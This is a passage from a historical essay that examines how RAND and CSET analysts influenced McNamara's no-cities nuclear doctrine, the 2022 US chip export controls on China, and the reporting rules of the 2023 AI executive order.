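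The order of these meetings helps show whether McNamara got his ideas from the analysts or chose ideas that suited views he already held. He disliked the war plan before Kaufmann spoke, so Kaufmann can't have given him the desire to change it. But McNamara could have rejected an all-out attack without adopting the no-cities doctrine. He could have asked for fewer bombs on each target, as the Army and Navy wanted, or followed WSEG-50 and concentrated on being able to retaliate. Within three months, his office was asking the Chiefs for ways to avoid Soviet cities.

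The Secretary's advisers gave him very little time to form an independent view. Two former RAND men controlled who was invited to brief him, and the speaker was a third. WSEG-50 would have had to reach him another way, as would an Air Force general who wanted the same hour of his time.

### Ellsberg's draft and the Chiefs' reply

In March McNamara told the Chiefs to review how the planners in Omaha worked. Kennedy had also ordered a new Basic National Security Policy, the document meant to set out the country's general military policy. According to Weapons and Warfare, Nitze gave the job of drafting the part on nuclear war to Rowen, who worked under him, and Rowen gave it to Ellsberg. Bettencourt, in *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements, ca. 1961*, adds that Ellsberg drew on flaws in the war plans that he had learned about at RAND. Ellsberg expected the military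 to oppose the draft and wrote a second paper to defend it.

On 5 May 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, sent the Chiefs a memorandum with the draft policy attached. Burr credits the drafting to Ellsberg. The Chiefs cabled it to commanders on 9 May. (Strategic Air Command's historians put this in May 1962, which must be a slip, since the replies came in the summer of 1961.) Gilpatric and McNamara wanted to know how soon the United States could:

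- hold back reserve forces from the first attack;
- avoid cities, industry and the centres from which enemy governments ruled;
- leave one or more communist countries out of the attack altogether;
- adjust how ready its forces were.

The reply, *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, shows what the military already wanted and what it did not. The Chiefs agreed that the country needed more control over its response, less unnecessary destruction and enough power left afterwards to impose its will. They also said that the existing plan was more flexible than it looked, since commanders could already exempt whole countries from attack or recall bombers after launch.

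But they objected to "controlled response and negotiating pauses", the part of the proposal that came closest to bargaining. They wrote that adopting it would "undermine the credibility of our deterrent and increase the risk of defeat". After a surprise attack, with headquarters and communications in ruins, commanders would need a simple plan. Many Soviet forces were close to cities. The policy would also work only if America's nuclear allies and the Soviet Union could fight with the same restraint.

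These objections make it hard to argue that everyone in the Pentagon was moving towards the doctrine anyway. The Chiefs had asked the planners on 1 April to study "additional flexibility", so shared circumstances can explain a more flexible plan, but not the specific kind of flexibility that the Chiefs resisted two months later.

Ellsberg's policy paper never became final policy. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House liked the emphasis on flexible response but thought a later draft, of 19 May, had not dealt properly with the problems of counterforce. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, wanted more conventional (non-nuclear) forces. McNamara reportedly decided that finishing the policy was not worth the argument. The Chiefs had advised him to change nothing until the policy was final, which would have meant no new options.

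### What changed in the war plan

The Chiefs' new instructions, which reached the planners three months late on 30 October 1961, divided the targets into three tasks. Task I covered the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons. Task II covered other military targets outside the main cities, such as tactical air bases, transport and military headquarters. Task III covered military targets inside cities, together with selected industry and government controls. The planners then combined the tasks into five options.

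| Option | When the United States would use it | Targets | Forces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected attack | Nuclear forces | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | Before an expected attack | Nuclear and other military forces | Those for Task III |
| III | On detecting an attack | Nuclear forces | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | On detecting an attack | Nuclear and other military forces | Those for Task III |
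| V | On detecting an attack | All three tasks | None |

The plan clearly reflects McNamara's wishes. In four of the five options, the United States would initially hold back the forces for Task III, and the president could exempt China or any of the Soviet Union's allies from attack. The Chiefs approved the plan, SIOP-63, on 19 June 1962. McNamara heard a briefing on part of it the next day, and the plan took effect on 1 August.

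When two options needed the same weapon for different targets, the planners still had to favour option V, the all-out attack. They gave option III the lowest priority, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. The instructions also reserved enough force for Task III to do "significant damage" to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities.

The plan also had little of the protected reserve that the doctrine required. In August 1962, the United States had 1,991 missiles and aircraft committed to the plan, of which only 247 were ballistic missiles. The planners needed those missiles to hit Soviet nuclear forces quickly at the start, so they could not save them to threaten cities later. They had to rely mainly on some of the bombers for a reserve. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's deputy director until January 1962, doubted that communications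 would survive a nuclear attack.

Complaints about the scale of the destruction had less effect. The new instructions called for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to bomber bases and missile sites, which Burr notes would take several weapons per target. The planners had about 80 weapons for the Moscow area, and they could not keep radioactive fallout on neighbouring countries within the Chiefs' own limits.

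This uneven result is good evidence that the analysts' ideas passed into policy. Kistiakowsky, the Army, the Navy and two regional commanders all wanted less destruction, and they largely failed to get it. A much smaller group backed the proposal to divide the attack so that cities could come last, and the Chiefs disliked important parts of it, yet it changed the structure of the plan. That group included Rowen, Enthoven and Ellsberg, who worked in or near McNamara's office. Access doesn't fully account for the difference. The analysts may have won partly because Power had less to lose from their proposal, since separate options let the Air Force keep all its targets and weapons, while a smaller attack would have threatened its budget.

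In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen's White House paper *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) proposed a small first strike on Soviet long-range forces that would spare civilians and keep weapons in reserve. The paper reached Lemnitzer before the Chiefs had issued their new instructions. The prospect of war over Berlin gave Kaysen his own reason to want a limited plan, which fits the explanation from shared circumstances. But the paper may not be independent support for that explanation, because a note on Kaysen's background in the same file records that he had worked on the Basic National Security Policy, and he may well have met the idea in Ellsberg's draft.

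### The Athens and Ann Arbor speeches

On 5 May 1962, exactly a year after Gilpatric's memorandum, McNamara explained the doctrine to NATO ministers at a secret session in Athens. In June he gave a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. McNamara (1962) said in *The No-Cities Doctrine* that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not "his civilian population". By keeping enough power in reserve to destroy Soviet society, the United States would give the Soviet Union a strong incentive not to attack American cities.

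He also attacked small national nuclear forces that operated independently, calling them "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". France was building such a force, and Britain had its own bombers.

The historians Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), and Francis Gavin, in *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001), think McNamara's strategic arguments were tied to Washington's desire to stop its European allies from building or keeping nuclear forces outside American control. The no-cities doctrine provided a military reason for stopping them. If the Soviet Union and the United States were sparing each other's cities and France destroyed Moscow, the bargain would collapse. One government therefore had to control all the alliance's weapons, and that would naturally be the American one.

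The audience at Athens and the passage on independent forces both fit this explanation well. McNamara would not have needed that passage if he had only wanted to describe a war plan. In his book on McNamara, Kaufmann treats the speeches as an effort to change the allies' views, and says that when they failed, McNamara went back to asking for more conventional forces.

But alliance politics explains why McNamara announced the doctrine, and probably how he phrased it, better than it explains why the war plan changed. Ellsberg drafted his proposal in the spring of 1961, and the Chiefs sent out the new targeting instructions that October, more than six months before the Athens speech. The instructions were top secret, which made them a poor way to persuade the French, and McNamara could have given the speech without anyone reassigning bombers and missiles for five separate options.

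Anyone who starts from the speeches will therefore overestimate the part that justification played. They will also overestimate Kaufmann's part, because he helped write McNamara's speeches and papers.

### Brodie's account of where the ideas came from

Brodie (1965), in *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*, complained that Kaufmann's 1964 book never said where McNamara's ideas had come from. Brodie traced them to a small group at RAND around Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the bomber-basing study, and thought writers such as Henry Kissinger and Raymond Aron were too broad in crediting RAND as a whole. The group included Rowen, Enthoven and Kaufmann, and kept somewhat apart from the rest of RAND. Wohlstetter had turned down a job in the administration but still consulted for it. Hitch was a friend of the group whose main interests lay elsewhere.

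Brodie, who was still at RAND, had observed the group closely and disagreed with much of what it wanted. He thought McNamara put far too much weight on conventional forces. He doubted that the United States should fight another war on the scale of Korea without at least threatening to use nuclear weapons, and he saw no evidence that ten more divisions would have prevented the building of the Berlin Wall. On conventional forces, McNamara was choosing between people from the same think tank, so "the RAND view" is a misleading phrase for the no-cities period, as it is for the argument over centralising the Pentagon's research.

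Kaufmann held some of his views before he joined RAND, including his preference for conventional forces. In 1956, the year he joined, he published an essay attacking "massive retaliation", the Eisenhower administration's threat to answer aggression with nuclear weapons.

Brodie suspected that McNamara had recruited the RAND economists because he loved systems analysis, and that they "just happened to entertain a special philosophy" of war that had nothing to do with the method. If Brodie was right, McNamara did not hire them for their doctrine, so his later adoption of it is some of the best evidence in this history that analysts persuaded an official.

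The official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes McNamara's recruits as "like-minded civilians", which suggests that he chose people who already agreed with him. They could still have influenced his views on nuclear strategy. The history names cost-effectiveness and systems analysis as what Hitch and Enthoven brought, so they could have agreed with McNamara about how to manage the Pentagon before he had any opinion on targeting Soviet cities. Brodie found no sign that McNamara had studied strategy deeply before 1961.

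Brodie also argued that McNamara's ideas resembled the Wohlstetter group's too closely to have arisen independently. Officials who borrow an idea rarely keep track of where they got it. Brodie had reasoned the same way about the Royal Air Force. A British air marshal, Sir John Slessor, once told him that the RAF could not have taken its ideas about bombing from the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, because Slessor had never heard his superiors mention Douhet. Brodie replied that the two sets of ideas were too alike in detail to have arisen separately.

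The argument is stronger for some ideas than for others. Many people wanted more conventional forces in 1961. Kennedy had read widely on limited war as a senator and, in Brodie's view, was ready to accept any strategy that relied less on nuclear weapons. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, wanted a conventional build-up for his own reasons. General Maxwell Taylor had written a book criticising Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons, and WSEG-50 supported the same conclusion. As with the number of missiles, a view this popular is hard to trace to one source. Sparing cities while keeping a reserve to threaten them was a much rarer idea, so it is a better clue to where the policy came from.

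A common source still does not show that anyone had to hold a government job, since McNamara learned the doctrine from a consultant. Rowen and Enthoven mattered because they were in government the following week to turn a briefing into questions that the Chiefs had to answer.

### McNamara's retreat

McNamara soon gave up the doctrine in public. He switched to "assured destruction" in December 1963 and announced it in February 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. Assured destruction meant that the United States could be certain of destroying the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. The Defense Department's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* calls him "adamant" about this requirement, which took priority over limiting damage to the United States.

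*Promise and Power*, Shapley's 1993 biography of McNamara, gives several reasons for the change. The British and French were angry about McNamara's Ann Arbor speech. The doctrine also sounded like a plan to strike first, because hitting missile sites is most effective while the missiles are still in them. Two of SIOP-63's five options did call for strikes before a Soviet attack. Finally, the Air Force used counterforce to justify larger budgets.

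The last problem was that McNamara's own doctrine gave the Air Force its best argument for more Minutemen. If it takes two American missiles to be confident of destroying one Soviet missile in its silo, a counterforce strategy requires 1,000 more American missiles when the Soviet Union builds 500 more silos. The force needed for assured destruction grows much less, because the number of large Soviet cities stays the same.

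McNamara's retreat from the no-cities doctrine is the strongest evidence against the analysts' lasting influence. Kaufmann was still a consultant, Rowen stayed until 1964, and Enthoven was promoted in the year McNamara announced assured destruction. If like-minded staff had kept the doctrine in place, it should have lasted at least until they left. McNamara's new position also looked much like WSEG-50, the study he had heard in his first week and set aside.

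However, the analysts may have changed their minds along with him. When Kaysen criticised the reasons for the missile force in 1963, he expected Enthoven to write the new ones. An adviser who helps an official replace one doctrine with another still has influence, even if he is no longer promoting the idea he arrived with.

The options also stayed in the war plan. Burr writes that SIOP-63 shaped American nuclear planning until the mid-1970s, long after McNamara had stopped talking about sparing cities. By that measure, the analysts' work also outlasted their time in the Pentagon.

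The structure of SIOP-63 survived because keeping it was easier than starting again, not because of continued belief in the no-cities doctrine. Aircraft crews needed different targets under different options, and the plan had taken its overworked planners about eight months. McNamara did not push for another systematic revision, and the plan still called for the excessive destruction that had appalled him. He said years later that in a crisis he could have cut back the strikes to the right scale. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, his staff still lacked the limited options they wanted, and the Pentagon took until the late 1970s or early 1980s to provide them. The analysts' lasting achievement was to divide the attack into parts, while their theory of how to bargain with those parts had much less effect on the plan.

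Shapley connects McNamara's interest in nuclear bargaining in 1961 and 1962 with his later belief that limited bombing could put pressure on North Vietnam. She also thinks the strategists' detached language appealed to him because it helped him control his own emotions about nuclear war. If that is right, his temperament partly explains why he was persuaded, which people usually credit to Kaufmann's briefing, and it would have inclined him towards a similar theory from someone else.

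### Kaplan and Kuklick

Historians disagree about how much such ideas influenced policy. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), based partly on interviews, credits a small circle of civilian strategists with shaping American plans for using nuclear weapons. Li (2016), in a thesis on Kaufmann, counts him among the first civilian strategists to gain real influence over Pentagon decisions. But Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that strategists' ideas mostly justified decisions officials had already made on political grounds.

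Kuklick's view fits the missile force very well, since the reasons for it changed three years in a row while its size barely changed. It also fits much of what McNamara said at Athens and Ann Arbor. It fits the targeting instructions less well, because there the war plan changed first and the public explanation followed. If McNamara had only wanted a better explanation for the existing plan, he would have had no reason to spend a year making the Chiefs write a different plan.

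Kaplan's account is more convincing on the events of 1961, but it depends on interviews for some of its most important scenes, and people tend to emphasize their own part in a famous decision. Ellsberg's role is better documented than Kaufmann's. *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), a page on Ellsberg's website, lists his draft of 9 May 1961 alongside a copy that the Joint Chiefs declassified in 1983, so his authorship does not rest on memory alone. The written record for Kaufmann's briefing is thinner, and the best evidence that it worked is what McNamara's office asked for afterwards.

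No single analyst was clearly irreplaceable. If Kaufmann had been ill on 10 February, Rowen, Enthoven or Wohlstetter could have made much the same case, and another drafter from RAND might have written most of what Ellsberg wrote. The group as a whole was harder to replace. Without it, McNamara would probably still have demanded a less rigid plan, but his most likely advisers were officers who wanted to keep the old plan, officers who wanted a smaller one, and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, whose report WSEG-50 concluded that counterforce could not protect the country. None of them was pressing him to spare Soviet cities and hold them hostage. He might have adopted assured destruction two years sooner, with fewer options in the war plan.

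## Chip export controls and the researchers who joined the White House

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and restricted the equipment for making them. Several officials who worked on the policy had come from CSET, which had published detailed proposals on the subject before they took office. Anyone can compare those proposals with the rule, whereas the most important briefing on the no-cities doctrine left little written record.

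### What the rule restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine provisions. The main ones required a licence for:

- selling China high-performance chips, or computers that contain them;
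- supplying a chip factory in China, known as a "fab", that makes advanced chips;
- supplying Chinese supercomputers or makers of chipmaking equipment;
- helping an advanced Chinese fab as a "U.S. person", a term that covers green card holders as well as citizens, as Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, explains.

The bureau would normally refuse the licence if a Chinese company owned the fab, and would decide case by case if a multinational did. A fab counted as advanced if it made logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with the newer type of transistor. The nanometre figures name generations of chip technology, with lower figures for newer generations. Memory chips had separate limits.

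American companies design most AI chips but pay foreign fabs to make them, so the administration also used the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to a product made abroad if American equipment, software or know-how went into making it. Every advanced fab needed American equipment, so Washington could stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making similar ones for China.

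### The people and the dates

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names four people besides Matheny who had joined the administration by 2021. Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra had written CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to study how AI could strengthen national security.

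Their patron was Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with ChinaTalk, he says he created a directorate for technology and national security and saw chip export controls as part of his own responsibility. Chhabra coordinated technology work for Sullivan's staff.

| When | In government | Among the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Trump administration restricts sales to Huawei and presses the Dutch to block a sale of ASML's most advanced machines | CSET opens |
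| 2020 | It extends the foreign direct product rule to Huawei and restricts SMIC, China's leading chipmaker | Khan and Carrick Flynn publish their case for equipment controls |
| January 2021 | Biden takes office; his incoming staff already have instructions to work on equipment controls | Khan publishes his main proposals |
| March 2021 | Matheny joins the White House | NSCAI publishes its final report |
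| Early 2022 | Biden approves the controls | |
| June 2022 | Matheny leaves | |
| August 2022 | Officials tell Nvidia that it needs licences to sell its best AI chips to China | |
| October 2022 | The bureau issues the rule | |

Matheny left four months before the rule came out, but he was still at the White House when Biden approved the controls. Sullivan was already speaking of them as a plan at a Christmas party in 2021, where, according to The Wire China, he asked why the United States would not do the same to Russia "if we're planning to do this to China". Matheny could therefore have influenced the controls, although his colleagues were able to finish the work without him.

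### What the papers proposed

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China could run advanced fabs only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, built a longer plan on this:

1. The countries that make advanced chipmaking equipment stop selling it to Chinese fabs.
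2. China can't make advanced chips, so it has to keep importing them.
3. The exporting countries refuse chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights violators, while ordinary Chinese businesses go on buying.

In this plan, the United States had leverage because China kept buying chips. Khan warned that broad limits on chip sales could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

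The most important equipment was lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and comes from the Dutch company ASML. An older kind, immersion lithography, can still make fairly advanced chips. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), part of the commission's final report, recommended controls on both.

| | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
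|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese fabs | Normally refuse | Normally refuse advanced lithography machines | Normally refuse if the fab is Chinese-owned |
| Limit for logic chips | Several options, with 28 or 16 nm the most durable | 16 nm | 16 or 14 nm |
| Immersion lithography | Control it | Control it | Left a gap |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | Coordinate with the Dutch and Japanese | The United States went first, alone |
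| Advanced AI chips | Allow peaceful commercial sales | Allow sales, with certificates and quarterly reports | Normally refuse |

The policy of refusing licences matches Khan's proposal well, and it mattered because officials had usually approved such sales when they judged them case by case. Khan had also suggested exempting existing fabs in China owned by companies from the United States and allied democracies, which resembles the rule's softer treatment of multinationals.

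The 16-nanometre limit is a less impressive match, because other specialists who wanted to hurt China's plans more than American sales could easily have chosen it too. Khan estimated that a 45-nanometre limit would affect a Chinese equipment market worth $9.6 billion in 2021, and a 16-nanometre limit only $1.1 billion. Transistors also change structure at about 16 nanometres, so fabs need different tools, and China had very little capacity beyond that point.

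Officials altered some proposals and left out others. Khan wanted to control the technical information that foreign companies needed to repair machines China had already bought, but the rule instead restricted the people doing the repairs. Khan had also suggested vetting large purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese company could rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy, but none of the bureau's nine provisions covers this. Both Khan and NSCAI had wanted to stop Chinese chipmakers from acquiring immersion machines, but the acquisitions continued, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

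Khan did offer an argument for going further than the allies at first. If the United States restricted exports of its own equipment, it would have more "skin in the game" and could more easily persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why Washington had acted alone. The phrase is too common to show that he had read Khan, but the reasoning is similar. The two allies agreed to follow in January 2023.

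Khan and NSCAI agreed on a good deal, but they did not reach their views independently. NSCAI cited Khan's paper on what each kind of lithography machine could do and which other tools to consider, and Matheny was one of NSCAI's commissioners. The two reports' support for equipment controls therefore rests partly on the same evidence.

### Washington's earlier efforts

Concern about China's chip industry predated CSET. In January 2017, a White House panel urged the government to deter Chinese threats to the U.S. chip industry. That month, Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017) called China one of the few subjects on which Barack Obama's administration and Donald Trump's incoming team seemed to agree. Obama's officials had already stopped Chinese companies from buying several makers of high-end chips.

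Trump's officials then developed most of the legal tools. When they restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, many companies kept selling to it, because goods shipped from outside the United States didn't count as American exports. The administration closed this gap in 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC complied. In 2019 it had also pressed the Netherlands hard to stop a sale of EUV machines to SMIC, and the machines were never delivered.

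These government actions shaped some of the think tank researchers' proposals before the researchers influenced policy. Khan and Flynn published their paper after the US government had pressured the Dutch, and Khan's 2021 paper cited the Huawei case as evidence that the foreign direct product rule worked. McGuire told The Wire China that Trump's administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to cut China off.

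The researchers had instructions to work on equipment controls during the transition, so they also did not have to put the controls on the new administration's agenda. The Wire China doesn't say who gave the instructions. That person may have read CSET's papers, but can't have got the idea from the researchers' later work in government.

In June 2021 a White House review of supply chains recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021). Matheny and his colleagues were in the White House by then and could have contributed to the review, so it may not show that others reached the same view independently. The Trump measures are better evidence of that because they predate the group's time there.

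People outside the group also supported controls. Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, later criticised Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. *Rewire*, a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommended stronger equipment controls with allies. Because the equipment controls had so many supporters, it is hard to trace them to CSET.

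### From equipment to chips

The decision to stop selling advanced AI chips to China is harder to explain by earlier agreement. Khan had argued against restricting most civilian sales. NSCAI had warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably damage the American industry. For the most powerful AI chips, it proposed only checks on how buyers used them. The Wire China describes the chip restrictions as an extension of the researchers' original plan, so someone seems to have added them after January 2021.

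Buchanan's reason for wanting this went back to the summer of 2020, when he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power, because AI systems kept improving as companies used more of it to train them. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he says he and his colleagues arrived in 2021 with this conviction but "couldn't prove" it to anyone. Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while most officials were busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

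His account fits transmission well. A small group held an unusual view, a senior official listened, and the government did something that the group's published papers had advised against. But Buchanan gave this account three years later, and he was describing one of the proudest achievements of his career. Journalists have also credited different people. Semafor called Buchanan a key architect of the chip restrictions, former officials told The Wire China the same about Chhabra, and Ambrose described Sullivan the same way.

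Sullivan may have wanted a tougher policy anyway. In September 2022, he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible", according to ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. NSCAI's goal had been a lead of two generations. Sullivan could have learned the new goal from his staff, or already held it and hired people who would pursue it. Biden also had strong views. He told his team to keep the controls narrow but to "go for the jugular" in the wider competition with China.

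The slow process inside the government gives a little support to Buchanan's version, because the group would have had little persuading to do if officials had all agreed beforehand. But other departments could also have resisted a policy that Sullivan had chosen himself. Buchanan recalls someone telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that the government dealt in practice. He describes his view as "always maximalist" and says he would have liked to do more, and sooner. In hindsight, he mentions the more aggressive option of using the foreign direct product rule to ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese.

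The researchers' own work most likely shows in the technical limits. Buchanan says that if he could do it again, he would base the 2022 limit on chips on performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, as the government did a year later. Few senior officials would have had an opinion on this. A specialised choice like this one, or like the comparison of bombers and missiles at equal cost in McNamara's memorandum, is easier to trace to specialists than the general wish to get tough with China.

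A former official told The Wire China that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made steps already under way more urgent. Biden had approved the controls months earlier, so the exercises can't explain why he chose them.

Buchanan's group also gave other officials reasons they already accepted. The bureau justified the rule by citing China's weapons programmes, military modernisation and surveillance of its own people. Buchanan says these reasons were true and would have been enough even if AI had stopped improving. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, thinks the military argument was a "nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition. Either way, the public reasons are weak evidence of what persuaded Sullivan.

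### The personnel records and the funders

The personnel records that the Washington Examiner reported on in April 2026 show that Matheny hired Buchanan on an IPA assignment to help write AI policies. They don't show whether Buchanan proposed the chip restrictions, changed anyone's mind about them, drafted someone else's proposal, or argued unsuccessfully for a different policy.

The Trump administration rescinded a rule that Biden's officials had issued in January 2025 to govern sales of AI chips around the world. The 2022 controls on China were still in force, although the newspaper also writes that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports".

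The charge that Buchanan and Matheny served their funder's interests applies to export controls because they could help Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, by slowing its Chinese competitors. Buchanan replied that he answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

One of Khan's proposals helps test the charge that the researchers went into government to carry out their funder's agenda. Khan proposed that governments monitor who bought AI chips, so that they could restrict buyers who developed AI unsafely. This was close to Open Philanthropy's worries about catastrophe, so if the charge were true, it was one of the proposals the researchers had most reason to save. The 2022 rule includes no such system. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a ban on selling the chips to China makes it less necessary to monitor Chinese buyers.

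Critics have also connected the controls to Horizon's placement fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and that another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Horizon's first fellows started in the summer of 2022, after Biden approved the China controls, so they could not have started the policy, though they could have helped carry it out or extend it.

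Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, and Buchanan advises it and other companies. Their jobs are a fair reason to discount their current praise for the controls, but much weaker evidence about their motives in 2021, when Anthropic had just raised its first funding and both men had already published their views.

### Would the controls have happened without them?

The result of the replacement test depends on the person. If Buchanan had stayed at Georgetown, Khan, Chhabra, McGuire and Matheny would still have been there to make much the same argument, so his absence would probably have changed little. Chhabra was harder to replace. Former officials credit him with getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate, and a less capable coordinator might have produced a weaker rule or a later one. He had also worked with Brookings, another think tank,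 so Sullivan could have found him without CSET.

Without any of the group, the administration would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, since Trump's officials had begun doing so and Biden's team wanted to continue. But the ban on selling advanced AI chips would have been much less likely in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and over the next year many more officials came to see why AI chips mattered, so the group may have brought the ban forward by a year or two. That is still a large effect, because Chinese companies could have bought many of Nvidia's best chips in the meantime.

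On the document-only test, the equipment controls could have come from the papers alone. NSCAI took technical details from Khan's report, and any competent official could have done the same, although Matheny's seat on the commission may have helped. The 2022 chip ban could not have come from these papers, because they recommended restricting equipment, negotiating with the allies first and continuing to sell most chips to Chinese businesses.

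The ban is therefore the best evidence in this case that people mattered, but it doesn't show which people. Instructions from the transition would show who first asked for equipment controls, and drafts from 2021 would show when AI chips entered the plan and who added them. Comments from the four departments would show who objected, and the memorandum Biden approved in early 2022 would show his other options. Sullivan's notes and correspondence from before January 2021 would matter most. If they show that he already wanted to stop AI chip sales to China, he hired people who agreed with him. If they show no interest in the idea, his staff probably persuaded him.

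## RAND and the reporting rules in the 2023 executive order on AI

The researchers who worked on the chip controls had government jobs at the time, but Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott had already left the White House for RAND when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. RAND still helped to draft the order. Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that it contained everything Alstott had recommended to a Senate panel six weeks before the signing. Both texts are public, and they show that the claim is only partly true.

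### What developers had to report

Section 4 of the order dealt with safety and security. Its reporting rules, which appear in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, under a law on industry and national defence called the Defense Production Act. Companies had to tell the government:

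- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who held each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

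It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous. The order used computing power as a rough guide until the Commerce Department could set its own criteria.

| What the rule covered | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
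| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with fast connections between machines |

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, would take about 12 days to reach the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold.

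The reporting rules required a company to tell the government if its tests went badly, but they did not stop it from releasing the model or require it to get a licence.

### What RAND did

Most of what the public knows about RAND's part comes from a Politico story of December 2023. Cruz summarised the story in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (a title Alstott held) and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4.

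RAND described its work more modestly. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In a September 2025 reply, published in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it.

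These statements are consistent if Matheny was describing his colleagues' work in 2023. They don't show what the policymakers asked. Asking for help wording a rule that the White House has already chosen is a much smaller request than asking what the rules should be.

Nobody disputes that RAND helped with the order, but how much it helped is less certain than the number of articles suggests. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, for example, calls the order "heavily shaped" by RAND, but it cites Politico. Fox News and Cruz also cite Politico, so these accounts add little independent confirmation.

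### Jobs, contacts and publications

RAND's ideas could have reached the order through someone who held a government post, through former colleagues of the officials writing it, or through published documents.

Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired from CSET, is the obvious example of an official who could have put ideas like RAND's into the order without RAND's help. The personnel records that the Washington Examiner obtained do not show what he contributed to the order.

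Alstott and Matheny were the former colleagues. Alstott had been a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both men had also worked at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. They knew how the White House writes policy and probably knew some of the people writing the order.

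In a 2017 speech quoted by Fox News, Matheny, who was then at IARPA, told an effective altruism forum that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". He then described contracting and think tank work as other ways to have influence. By 2024, according to Cruz's letter, he was on the board of the Horizon Institute, so he helped oversee a programme that placed people in government while he ran a think tank outside it. The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped to do, but it doesn't show whether he succeeded with this order.

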